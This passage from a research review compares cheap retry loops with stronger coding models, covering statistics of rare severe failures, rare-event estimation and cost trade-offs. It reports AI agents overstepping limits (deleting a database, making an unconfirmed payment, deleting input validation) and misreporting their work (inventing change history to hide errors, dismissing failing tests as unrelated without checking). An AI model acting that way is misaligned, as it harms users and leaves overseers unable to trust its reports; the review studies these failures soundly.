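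The full method did protect the programs. Before each revision, it lists the functions and checks that security depends on, and it rejects any revision that removes or weakens them. In one case, a user asked the model to simplify the code, and the model deleted the function that validated user input. The scanner found nothing wrong because the database commands were still in a safe form, but the deleted function was on the list, so the method rejected the revision.

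All of this concerns damage to existing safeguards, so it applies most directly to repair. Resampling discards the previous version, so it can't weaken a safeguard over several rounds, only fail to write one.

### Incidents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* illustrates its measures with two real incidents that show how severe an agent's errors can be. An agent from the coding company Replit deleted a database, and Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites, made a financial transaction without asking for the required confirmation.

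In both incidents the agent caused the harm directly, not by writing code that passed its tests and failed later, so neither is a false acceptance. But they point to a separate danger of retry loops. An agent with access to a live database can destroy it during an attempt, before the tests run. Each retry is another opportunity for this to happen, even if the loop then rejects the code.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* rates an error as less severe if it affects only test or temporary data. The same command can ruin a company in one setting and do no harm in another, whichever model wrote it. An organization can therefore limit severity by restricting what an agent can access, even if it doesn't know what kinds of errors the agent makes.

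We can't tell from known incidents how often agents cause them, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without one. An agent that has caused three known disasters is still safer than one that has caused a single disaster if it has done ten times as much work. Publicity also distorts the count. A deleted database makes the news within hours, while a hidden error in accepted code may cause an outage a year later that no one traces back to a model. Finally, each incident involves one model on one task, so we don't know whether a stronger model would have avoided it.

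## How rare severe failures can be measured and compared

A retry loop that does severe damage on one task in 500 has a 37 percent chance of getting through a 500-task benchmark without doing any. Many of the benchmarks in the earlier sections have fewer tasks, so although they can show how often accepted code is wrong, they provide little evidence about rare, severe failures.

### What a clean benchmark rules out

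Let *p* be the chance of a severe failure on a task. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3/*n*

After 500 tasks with no severe failures, the upper bound on the severe failure rate is 0.6 percent. A company that runs the loop on 10,000 tasks a year could therefore still get up to 60 severe failures a year. Lowering the bound below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 tasks with no severe failures.

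Medical researchers call this the rule of three and apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The 0.6 percent is an upper limit, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make a side effect nobody has seen look more common than it is.

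Repeated runs of the same task don't count as independent tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports five runs on each of 26 customer-service tasks, or 130 runs per model. For a model with no severe failures in those runs, the upper bound on its severe failure rate would be 2.3 percent if the runs were independent, but about 11 percent if all five runs of a task always ended the same way.

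Comparing two models takes far more tasks. For a test at the usual 5 percent significance level with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (80 percent power), the standard approximation is

tasks per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If the stronger model fails severely on 1 task in 1,000 and the weaker one on 3 in 1,000, detecting the difference with 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level takes roughly 8,000 tasks for each model (7.84 × 0.00399 ÷ 0.000004). With only 500 tasks each, the expected numbers of severe failures are 0.5 and 1.5, and the weaker model would have no more severe failures than the stronger one about 38 percent of the time.

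### What software reliability theory implies for retries

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that limit, it would fail about once every 10 billion hours. Observing a single failure would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

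Few companies need that level of reliability from a function that deletes customer records. Butler and Finelli also describe an exception for code that runs seldom but takes little time to test, which includes much business software. If a function runs once a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, a million tests take 28 hours and represent about 2,700 years of use. However, the test inputs have to resemble real ones, and the tester needs a way to know the right answer to each.

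Without prior knowledge about a program, a clean record supports only a modest forecast. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derive the chance that a program which has run for a time *t*₀ without failing will run for a further time *t*:

chance of no failure = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After one clean month, the chance that the next month is also clean is 50 percent, and the chance that the next year is clean is 1 in 13. A clean record also applies only to the version of the program that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so the only way to trust a fix is to run the new version for a long time. Each retry in a loop produces a new version, and the loop stops as soon as one passes the tests.

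The rule of three also does not hold for the tests that the loop uses. Suppose a model writes only programs that fail on 1.5 percent of inputs, with a different fault each time. One such program has a 4.9 percent chance of passing 200 random tests, which is why 200 clean tests normally rule out a failure rate above 1.5 percent. But if the loop allows twenty attempts, the chance that at least one program passes is 63 percent. A valid bound requires fresh tests on the accepted program.

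Further testing and fixing improves a program less and less, because common faults show up first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analyzed, the expected time to the next failure less than quadrupled between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In another program, the first six faults caused failures on anywhere from 98 percent to 0.08 percent of inputs. Extrapolating this trend, Butler and Finelli calculated that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the aircraft standard, and that finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

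The faults that remain can take an extremely long time to cause a failure. In a 1984 study of IBM systems, Adams found that about 2 percent of faults caused most of the observed failures and that a third of faults almost never caused one, as Hatton recounts. Littlewood and Strigini put the rate for each fault in that third at about one failure in 5,000 years of running. If a company uses cheap models that retry until the tests pass to produce 10,000 programs, and each contains such a fault, it should expect about two failures a year. Adams's figures measure how often failures occur, not how serious they are, which depends on what the programs do.

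Combining several checks can lower the rate of missed severe errors, but their miss rates can be multiplied only if the checks miss errors independently. Visible tests and a reviewing model that each miss 1 percent of severe errors would then together miss 1 in 10,000. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can establish such independence without the testing it is meant to replace. In their example, two versions of a program fail together once in 10 million hours. A team could run them for a century, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently.

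### When a few failures cause most of the loss

Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 delivered errors cost $100 to fix and one costs $1 million. The true average is about $1,100 per error, but no sample of 500 errors can have an average close to that. Such a sample has a 61 percent chance of containing no million-dollar error, in which case its average is $100. With one such error, the average is about $2,100, and with two it is about $4,100.

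Comparisons are just as unstable. If two models have this distribution of losses and each contributes 500 errors to the sample, there is a 48 percent chance that only one model's errors will include any million-dollar losses. That model will look at least 21 times as harmful as the other, although they are equally harmful.

A similar imbalance appears in real programs, though in the number of failures rather than in dollars. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, using the specification from Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. The 48 programs that passed 200 acceptance tests were then run on the same million random inputs. Of these, 27 had no failures. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs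 and accounted for more than half of all the failures. The average was 387 failures per program with it and 173 without it.

That program fails on about 1 percent of inputs, so it had a 12 percent chance of passing 200 random tests. Repeating the experiment might well turn up no such program, or two, and give a very different average.

There are three common ways to report such results. One is to count errors by severity class, such as minor, serious and catastrophic, and to give an upper bound on the error rate for any class with none. This method doesn't require putting a price on each error, and one disaster can't dominate the result. But it treats all errors in the top class alike, and a buyer can't tell from the counts how many minor errors are worth accepting to avoid a catastrophic one.

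Another option is to report an upper percentile, such as the loss that only 5 percent of errors exceed. It varies much less from sample to sample than the average, but it doesn't reflect how bad the worst cases are. In the invented example, the 95th percentile is $100. Ron and colleagues also combined their programs in groups of three, using majority vote. This lowered the highest number of failures from 10,469 to 419, but the 95th percentile only from 429 to 419. A higher percentile doesn't solve the problem when there are so few programs. The 99th percentile for single programs was 6,004 failures, although no program had between 1,000 and 10,000.

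Expected loss is what a buyer ultimately needs, and it is the hardest to estimate. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, builds on a formula by Srivastava and Sah:

expected loss = chance of failure × chance that the failure leads to harm × average severity of the harm

Splitting the loss this way lets evaluators estimate each part from separate evidence. Hidden tests can show that the deletion function mishandles an empty list, usage records can show how often the list is empty, and the company can estimate the cost of losing its customer table. The combined estimate is still only as reliable as its least reliable part. *R-BED* requires evaluators to disclose heavy tails, underreporting and failures with a shared cause.

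It seems best to report the number of errors in each class first, then a range for expected loss. If a sample of 500 errors contains none that cost $1 million, then by the rule of three, their true rate could be as high as 0.6 percent. The average loss per error could be anywhere from the sample's $100 to about $6,100, so reporting only $100 would be misleading.

### How recent work on agents scores severity

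*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes heavy-tailed severity as common among agents, meaning that most failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Existing scales don't capture this well. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* counts a low-severity violation as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1, so the worst possible violation counts only as much as four low ones. These weights keep the score stable, but they rate a deleted database far too close to a small billing mistake. The paper leaves safety out of its overall reliability score so that good averages on other measures can't hide rare disasters.

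Its results are relevant to whether weaker models make worse errors. Among 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable from each company broke the rules least often. Whichever model broke a rule, the severity was mostly low to moderate. This suggests that greater ability reduces the number of violations more than their average severity. But the tasks with the most detailed safety analysis were about customer service, not programming, a language model did the grading, and 26 tasks are too few to draw conclusions about rare disasters.

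*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) is closer to the subject and classifies failures by coding assistants. The first author developed the classification from 118 GitHub reports, and trained annotators then applied and extended it. The researchers scored severity on a five-point scale that combines the damage with the effort needed to repair it. Level 4 covers severe failures that people can reverse only with extensive work, such as an assistant inventing a project's change history to conceal its errors. Researchers could also use the scale on accepted code, but they can't calculate a failure rate from these reports or from the incidents in the previous section.

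### An experiment that would answer the question

The experiment should test a weaker and a stronger model, each with a single attempt, in a resampling loop and in a repair loop, which makes six arms. The loops are separate because resampling and repair can have different effects. All six arms need the same tasks and visible tests, fixed before any model starts.

For each task, each model would write one first attempt, which all three of its arms would share. In the one-attempt arm, the agent would accept or reject that attempt. If it failed, one loop would continue by resampling and the other by repair. Differences between a model's arms then couldn't come from one arm starting with a better attempt.

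The researchers would run hidden tests on everything the loops accept. People who don't know which model or procedure produced a result would then grade each error by severity. Because these graders might recognize a model from the style of its code, it would help to give them a description of what the program does wrong in its intended setting instead of the code. They should also grade a sample of the errors that the visible tests caught, for comparison.

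Hidden tests miss errors too, and in several experiments described in earlier sections, a stronger model's mistakes were harder to catch. The count of hidden errors may therefore understate the stronger model's errors more than the cheaper model's. Experts could check for this by reading a random sample of the programs that passed all the hidden tests.

The agents should work in an isolated copy of a realistic system, with every action recorded, because agents can do damage before any test runs. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the chance of at least one harmful action in *T* steps as 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*, where *h* is the chance at each step. If *h* is 1 in 10,000, the risk is 0.5 percent for one 50-step attempt and 4.9 percent for ten. Counting severe errors only in the final code would leave out this added risk from retrying.

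The two models' results should be paired, meaning compared task by task. Only tasks on which exactly one model fails severely help show which is safer. In the example with rates of 1 and 3 in 1,000, pairing reduces the required number of tasks from about 8,000 to 4,000 if the stronger model fails only where the weaker one also fails. If their failures are unrelated, pairing barely reduces the number.

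Testing whether the weaker model's errors are worse on average takes less work, because it involves only the errors and not all the tasks. Suppose that 20 percent of the weaker model's accepted errors are severe, compared with 10 percent of the stronger model's. By the same formula, about 200 errors from each model would be enough to detect this difference. Collecting them takes about 1,600 tasks if the weaker model delivers errors on 12 percent of tasks, and about 3,900 if the stronger one does so on 5 percent.

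By Anthropic's worked example of a one-hour session, 8,000 attempts with Fable 5.2 would cost about $8,000 in tokens. The main expense would be preparing thousands of realistic tasks with good hidden tests, and then paying experts to grade the errors. Existing studies already supply most of the parts:

| Part of the experiment | Study that comes closest |
|---|---|
| Weaker and stronger models with the same tasks, visible tests and number of retries | Chen and colleagues' software updates |
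| Resampling and repair after the same failed first attempts | Verma |
| Hidden tests on code accepted at once and after repair | Ahmed and colleagues |
| A very large set of hidden inputs | Ron and colleagues |
| Reviewers who don't know who wrote the code | The March 2026 review by project maintainers |
| Severity grades by people | Bai and colleagues; *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* |

None of these studies graded the severity of errors from weaker and stronger models in loops on the same tasks.

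### Seeded hazards and stress inputs

Researchers can reduce the number of tasks by planting the conditions for a disaster. A seeded hazard might be a deletion request that can arrive empty, or a backup folder that looks like clutter. The overall rate then follows from two smaller questions:

rate of severe failure = share of real tasks with the hazard × chance of severe failure when it is present

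Suppose that 1 real task in 100 contains a hazard, and that the stronger model fails on 10 percent of those tasks and the weaker one on 30 percent. Their overall failure rates are 1 and 3 in 1,000, as before. If every test task contains the hazard, about 60 tasks per model are enough to detect the difference, instead of about 8,000.

Planting hazards works only if models behave the same way with a planted hazard as with a natural one, and if researchers know how common the hazard is. A model that recognizes a planted hazard may be unusually careful. The method also can't measure hazards that nobody thought of, which may be the ones that developers' own tests miss. If the weaker model does worse on one hazard and better on another, the comparison depends on how often each occurs in real work.

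Stress testing applies the same idea to finished code by running an accepted program on inputs such as empty lists, enormous numbers or many simultaneous requests. Because running code costs much less than having a model write it, testers can try millions of inputs. This works well for finding faults, but poorly for measuring how often they cause failures in normal use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, noting that "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability".

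A program that survives stress inputs can still fail on ordinary ones. A bridge that holds twice its normal load will hold the normal load, but a program that handles a million customer numbers may fail when given none. Littlewood and Strigini therefore regard stress testing of software mainly as an aid to debugging.

### Importance sampling

The methods so far change the task or the program's input. Importance sampling changes the model so that it fails more often, and then corrects for the change. If the altered model writes a certain faulty program with probability 0.2 and the original model with probability 0.0002, each occurrence counts as only a thousandth of a failure. With *n* outputs from the altered model,

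estimated failure rate = sum over the failures of (original probability ÷ altered probability) ÷ *n*

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) applies this to a security flaw in code. The model has to write code that compares two secret tokens and always takes the same time. An ordinary comparison gives the right answer, but its running time can reveal information about the secret. Both the original Qwen3-8B and a version with extra training against the flaw typically produced no flawed solutions in 2,000 attempts, so a sample of that size can't show whether the training helped. A direct measurement took a few hundred thousand solutions.

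Reichherzer and colleagues instead reversed the change that the training had made to the model's token probabilities, and continued in that direction past the model as it was before that training, until the flaw was common. They then estimated the failure rates of the unaltered models, both by importance sampling and by extending the trend in the failure rate back to those models. With up to about 1,000 graded outputs, they could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

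For importance sampling to work, the altered model has to produce every important kind of failure that the original produces. If it produces only one kind, the estimate will usually be too low, however many samples are taken. Reichherzer and colleagues found that importance sampling gave badly wrong estimates on longer functions, where the failure could take several forms. Extending the trend avoided the largest errors, but it assumes that the trend continues where nobody has measured it.

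Long outputs cause another problem, because the correction multiplies the probability ratios of all the tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1 percent at each token, always in the same direction, the ratio after 1,000 tokens is about 21,000. A few outputs with very large weights can determine the whole estimate, just as a few disasters determine an average loss.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tried to control this while training the altered model. For simple events rarer than 1 in 10 million, such as certain tokens appearing, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. But with 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude). That might be accurate enough to tell a negligible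 risk from a serious one, but not to show that one model is three times as safe as another.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the original model rather than an altered one, and shifts effort during generation towards the most informative partial outputs. This should help most when a half-written program already shows signs of the failure, and little when one late line causes it.

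Importance sampling requires detailed token probabilities and often the model's weights, so a model's developers and users of open models can use it, but customers of a commercial model usually can't. These experiments also cover only a single output for a fixed prompt. A retry loop involves several attempts and their test results, and the only failures that matter are those that pass the tests.

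### Extrapolating from the largest observed risks

A severe error that never occurs in a trial may still have a measurable probability on some tasks. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such probabilities to forecast how often models would give dangerous answers after release. They measured the probability of a harmful answer to each question in a small sample, then extrapolated from the ten riskiest questions to much larger numbers of questions.

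In their model, the logarithm of the highest risk shrinks in size by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of questions. The same model can be applied to a retry loop, with tasks in place of questions. Suppose the riskiest task in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance of a severe accepted error, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from −4 to −3. If that continues, it will be −2.25 for the riskiest task in 10,000 and about −1.7 for the riskiest in 100,000, or chances of about 0.6 percent and 2 percent.

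Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to test forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 questions. For dangerous instructions, 72 percent of the forecasts for the riskiest question were within a factor of ten of the true risk, and 34 percent were too low. The method assumes that later questions resemble the sample and that the sample reaches far enough into the tail for the trend to hold. A company that tested its coding agent on internal reports and then started using it on payment software would break the first assumption. The forecast can change considerably with another sample because it is based on ten questions.

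Measuring the individual risks is harder for code. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly from the model. A severe programming error can take too many forms to list, so researchers would have to run the loop many times on each task and check every accepted result. Measuring a risk of 1 in 10,000 on a single task would take tens of thousands of runs.

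The method is also less reliable for choosing between models than its individual forecasts might suggest. Jones and colleagues used it to predict whether the riskiest question would come from a larger set written by a cheap model or a smaller set written by an expensive one. It was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always giving the more common answer. When the true risks differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79 percent of the time.

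## Choosing between a cheap loop, a strong model and a mixture of the two

A company may know how often each procedure delivers a wrong result and still not know which to use. The choice also depends on what a right result is worth, what a wrong one costs, and what the work costs to produce and review:

value per task = *B* × *R* − Σ *L*ₛ × *W*ₛ − computing cost − review cost

*B* is the benefit of a right result, and *R* is the fraction of tasks that end with one. *W*ₛ is the fraction of tasks that end with an accepted error of severity class *s*, and *L*ₛ is the average cost of such an error. A visible failure counts as zero because the company loses only the computing cost. If we combine all the classes, the second term is the delivered-error rate times *L*, the average cost of an error.

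Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, propose a similar rule, with separate prices for errors, delays and unanswered questions. They price an error in medical diagnosis, for example, at $333, which is the average malpractice payout multiplied by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit. This leaves out the losses of patients who don't sue. A software company would make the same mistake if it counted refunds but not its customers' losses.

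### Three procedures for the same workload

In the invented workload from the section on repeated sampling, 80 percent of tasks are easy and 20 percent are hard. The weaker model delivers wrong results on 9.7 percent of tasks when it makes up to twenty attempts, compared with 1.2 percent for the stronger model with one attempt.

A company can also combine the two by giving the weaker model one attempt and sending the task to the stronger model only if the visible tests fail. The weaker model's attempt is wrong but passes the tests on 1.8 percent of tasks, and it fails them on 25.2 percent (7.2 percent easy and 18 percent hard). The stronger model then makes one attempt at each failed task, which adds wrong solutions that pass on another 0.072 × 0.002 + 0.18 × 0.05 = 0.9 percent of tasks. In total, 2.7 percent of tasks end with a wrong solution that passes the tests, and the stronger model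 works on only a quarter of the tasks.

The next table assumes that a correct result is worth $10. An attempt costs 1.25 cents with the weaker model and $1.00 with the stronger one, as in Anthropic's example of a one-hour session.

| Procedure | Right | Wrong, accepted | Computing cost | Value if an error costs $5 | $50 | $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, up to twenty attempts | 87.9% | 9.7% | $0.03 | $8.27 | $3.93 | −$39.56 |
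| Weaker model once, then stronger model once | 92.7% | 2.7% | $0.26 | $8.87 | $7.64 | −$4.57 |
| Stronger model once | 92.4% | 1.2% | $1.00 | $8.18 | $7.66 | $2.44 |

The cheap loop is worth less than one attempt by the stronger model once an error costs more than about $6, and less than leaving the tasks undone once an error costs more than about $91. The combination beats the loop at any error cost, because it also gets more tasks right, and it beats the stronger model alone until an error costs about $49. If the stronger model gets up to three attempts, both alone and in the combination, that $49 threshold falls to about $40.

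To do no more total harm than one strong attempt, the loop's errors would have to be about eight times milder on average.

Rare disasters can change which choice is best. In the earlier example, 999 of every 1,000 errors cost $100 and one costs $1 million, so the average error costs about $1,100. A company that had seen only the $100 errors would choose the stronger model and expect to gain about $7 per task. At the true average, even the stronger model loses money, because it breaks even at about $710 per error.

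Human review is worth paying for if the share of errors it catches, times the false-acceptance share, times the cost of an error, exceeds the price of the review. If a $20 review catches half of the errors, it is worth paying for on the loop's results when an error costs more than about $400. The threshold for the stronger model's results is about $3,200, because far fewer of them are wrong. The money a cheap loop saves on computing may therefore go to reviewers.

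Real price differences between models are often smaller than 80 to 1. On large refactoring tasks, *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) reports that GLM-5 solved 36.5 percent at $0.24 per task and GPT-5.2 solved 41.2 percent at $3.60. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost the most, at $4.77, but solved fewer than GPT-5.2. If the invented workload used the $0.24 and $3.60 prices, the combination would cost less overall than the stronger model alone as long as an error cost less than about $160, because each avoided attempt by the stronger model would save more than at the original prices.

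Zellinger and Thomson found a much lower break-even point on hard maths questions. Once an error cost more than $0.10, a large Qwen model working alone generally did better than a small model that handed on the questions it was unsure about. But that experiment had no tests, and the small model judged its own answers. With Llama 3.1 405B as the first model, handing on questions was still the better choice at $10,000 per error, because that model was unusually good at recognizing its mistakes. The first model's accuracy matters less here than how reliably its errors can be spotted.

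### If the attempts are not independent

The calculation assumes that the two models' attempts are independent within each class of task. Dropping this assumption changes the combination's delivered-error rate very little. The weaker model would still contribute 1.8 percent and the stronger model could add between 0 and 1.2 percent, so the total lies between 1.8 and 3.0 percent.

The number of right results depends more on whether the two models fail on the same tasks. If the weaker model fails visibly on every task the stronger one gets wrong, the combination gets 90.6 percent of tasks right instead of 92.7 percent, and so does worse than the stronger model alone. Real coding tasks look somewhat like this. NS, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Scrouting*, compared published results on three sets of GitHub issues and found that the strongest model also solved 77 to 94 percent of the issues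 a weaker model solved.

A formula from Zellinger and Thomson shows the effect of such overlap. If the first model hands over a fraction *d* of tasks,

unsolved = (1 − *d*) × *e*₁ + *d* × *e*₂ + cov(handed over, second model fails) − cov(handed over, first model fails)

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the fractions each model leaves unsolved when working alone. The covariances measure how much more often a model fails on the tasks handed over than on tasks in general. In the invented workload this gives 20.2 + 1.9 + 3.6 − 18.4 = 7.3 percent. The 3.6 is there because hard tasks are hard for both models, and it grows if they also struggle with the same tasks within each class.

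The loop's 9.7 percent error rate depends far more on the assumption that attempts are independent. If the weaker model wrote the same program on every attempt, retrying would change nothing and the loop would deliver errors on 1.8 percent of tasks. If it always solved one hard task in twenty and never solved the other hard tasks, its average success rate would be the same, but the loop would deliver errors on about 13 percent of tasks.

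### What a failed attempt says about the task

Each visible failure, as explained earlier, makes it more likely that the task is hard. Let *h* be the fraction of hard tasks, and let *f*ₕ and *f*ₑ be the chances that one attempt at a hard or an easy task fails the tests. After *k* failures,

chance that the task is hard = *h* × *f*ₕ^*k* ÷ [*h* × *f*ₕ^*k* + (1 − *h*) × *f*ₑ^*k*]

For the weaker model, *f*ₕ is 0.9 and *f*ₑ is 0.09, so each failure multiplies the odds by ten.

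| Failures by the weaker model | Chance that the task is hard | Weaker model's next attempt: right / wrong but passes | Stronger model's attempt: right / wrong but passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 73% / 1.8% | 92% / 1.2% |
| 1 | 71% | 29% / 3.9% | 78% / 3.6% |
| 2 | 96% | 8% / 4.8% | 71% / 4.8% |

The earlier rule for deciding on another attempt still applies, with the price of the attempt added to its expected harm. When a stronger model is available, the question is which option has the highest value. At $10 per right result, the answer after the first failure is:

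- If an error costs less than about $6, let the weaker model try once more before passing the task on.
- If it costs between $6 and about $187, pass the task on at once.
- If it costs more than that, report the failure and leave the task to a person.

If each error costs more than $49, it would have been better to start with the stronger model. At $50 per error, the weaker model should get a second attempt if no stronger model is available. Being able to send failures to a stronger model therefore reduces the number of attempts the weaker one should get.

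Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a threshold for answers that come without a pass or a fail. The agent should pass the task on when

chance that its answer is right < stronger model's chance of being right − cost of passing on ÷ cost of an error

This rule also applies to code that has passed. When the weaker model passes on its first attempt, the result is right 97.6 percent of the time. The stronger model would be right on 97.2 percent of those tasks, and at $1 per attempt and $50 per error the threshold is 95.2 percent, so the agent should keep the result. When the weaker model passes on its second attempt, the result is right only 88.4 percent of the time and the threshold is 90.0 percent, so the stronger model should redo the task even though all the tests passed. An agent that discards its record of failed attempts can't apply this rule.

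Shaikh proves that the loss from using an estimated chance is limited by the error in the estimate. Shaikh also warns that confident mistakes are the main danger, because an agent that is sure of a wrong answer never asks for help.

*Escalate on Failure* reports results consistent with changing method after repeated failure. After four failed tries in fast mode, six more fast tries solved 7 of the 27 remaining exercises. In another run, two tries in the slower reasoning mode solved 20 of 28. Switching after two or three failures instead of four gave no clear gain and took longer, because more exercises reached the slow mode. Adding a second model for the last two tries made no measurable difference. Starting the reasoning tries in a new conversation probably helped a little. Two runs that did this solved 222 and 219 of the 225 exercises, while three that kept the old conversation solved 215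 to 217.

### Experiments with perfect gates

Many experiments on passing work to a stronger model use the same tests to decide when to stop and to score the final result. These experiments can measure cost, but they cannot detect errors that the tests miss.

In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) simulated giving 466 GitHub issues to GLM-4.7-Flash, which has 30 billion parameters, and passing an issue to the 355-billion-parameter GLM-4.7 if the small model ran out of time or its patch failed. They based the simulation on separate runs of the two models. The combination used 16.4 percent fewer GPU-hours than the large model alone and solved 73.4 percent of the issues instead of 71.2 percent.

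Zhou and colleagues emphasize that the savings did not reduce accuracy, which their design guaranteed. A patch counted as finished only if it passed the benchmark's own scoring tests, so the small model could never deliver a wrong one, and the combination solved every issue that the large model solved or the small model solved in time. A company has no such tests for a new issue. The savings were also modest, because the small model spent a long time on issues it then failed to solve. The average time per issue rose from 42 to 85 minutes.

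Choosing what to do after a failure can save more. *CodeRescue* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4-nano attempt about 27,300 programming problems, then compared three responses to each failure: letting the small model repair its program, having it start again with a new plan, or handing the problem to the larger GPT-5.4.

| Response to a failure | Failures fixed | Cost per failure (thousandths of a dollar) |
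|---|---|---|
| Always repair | 27.5% | 1.24 |
| Always start again | 45.3% | 1.59 |
| Always use the larger model | 68.6% | 7.22 |
| Trained model chooses, limited budget | 71.7% | 2.56 |
| Trained model chooses, no limit | 81.7% | 5.51 |

Starting again worked better than repair for the small model, as it did in Verma's experiments. All the percentages are too high for an ordinary workload, because He and colleagues excluded failures that none of the three responses fixed, which made up around 30 percent of all the problems attempted.

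Of the failures kept, the larger model alone solved 45 percent, the small model alone solved 28 percent, and both solved 27 percent. The small model had two chances and the larger model had one, so luck would produce some of the cases that only the small model solved. The 28 percent therefore doesn't prove that the small model has skills the larger one lacks.

Switching models during an attempt is riskier than switching between attempts. *TwinRouterBench* (2026) covers three systems that choose a model for each step, and all three lost money on GitHub issues. Each attempt took 8 to 13 model calls, and one call to a model that was too weak could ruin the whole attempt.

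The published savings are also hard to compare. Providers charge less for the part of a prompt that a model has recently processed, so switching to another model means paying full price for the whole prompt. *TurnCost* (2026) examines five cost-saving systems and finds that three ignore this.

### Experiments scored with separate tests

In *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a cheap model worked on a GitHub issue for three turns, and a trained scorer then predicted from the record whether it would succeed. If the scorer predicted failure, a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, started again from the original issue. It did not see the cheap model's reasoning, because that tends to lead the stronger model into the same mistakes, as with anchoring in repair.

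Reading the first three turns worked better than judging from the issue alone. Son and colleagues scored each method on a scale where 0 means no better than splitting the issues at random, and 1 means matching the stronger model's success at the cheap model's cost. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the cheap model, the method that read the three turns scored 0.78, about 0.15 higher than the one that didn't.

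NS and colleagues used a cheap 7-billion-parameter model to explore the project first and write a page of notes on the relevant files and how to reproduce the bug. The system then chose one of four larger models to write the patch. It solved 159 of 266 issues at $0.23 per solved issue, while the best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 158 at $1.27. But always choosing the cheapest of the four did equally well, so the savings came from the notes and the choice of model added nothing. The system also ran each claimed reproduction of the bug, and most did not reproduce it.

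These two experiments show that cheaper models don't always solve fewer issues. Neither system used visible tests to accept a patch, so the results don't show how many unsolved issues a developer would have mistaken for finished work.

In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, Rykhtik (2026) gave two small models 72 tasks in Python, SQL and shell scripts. Rykhtik used public checks to decide whether to accept each first answer, then scored it with separate tests. The checks accepted 54 first answers from Ornith 1.5 9B, of which 17 were wrong, and 49 from Gemma 4 E4B, of which 9 were wrong.

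Those answers could not trigger a second attempt, and neither could the wrong programs that passed every public test in Jha's experiments. Even a perfect model that took over every visible failure could have raised Ornith's final score to at most 76.4 percent and Gemma's to at most 87.5 percent. One retry from scratch raised Ornith's score from 51.4 to 59.7 percent and Gemma's from 55.6 to 62.5 percent. The limits would be higher with a good test suite, because the public checks were weak (16 of the 40 Python tasks had no examples to run). In the invented workload, the corresponding loss is the 1.8 percent of tasks on which the weaker model's first attempt is wrong but passes.

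### Tests held back for a final check

Reducing that loss requires a better gate. The simplest improvement is to keep some tests out of the loop and run them once on the accepted result. They catch code that fits the visible tests too closely, such as a table of stored answers, and take little work beyond writing them. If the result fails, the agent should pass the task to a stronger model or a person, because sending the test output back into the loop would make these tests visible too.

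When Chen and colleagues had models write whole programs, the edge input served as such a check. Of the wrong programs that had already passed the typical input and the model's own tests, the edge input rejected 8 of 9 by gpt-oss-20b, 5 of 10 by qwen3.6-35b-a3b and 4 of 15 by GPT-5.6-luna.

The agent should not be able to overrule a check. In *FeatureArc*, 367 stages ended with a failing test that the agent had written itself. In 321 of them, the agent reported that the failure was unrelated or had been there before, but it had confirmed this on the earlier code in only 23 cases.

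### Property-based and mutation testing

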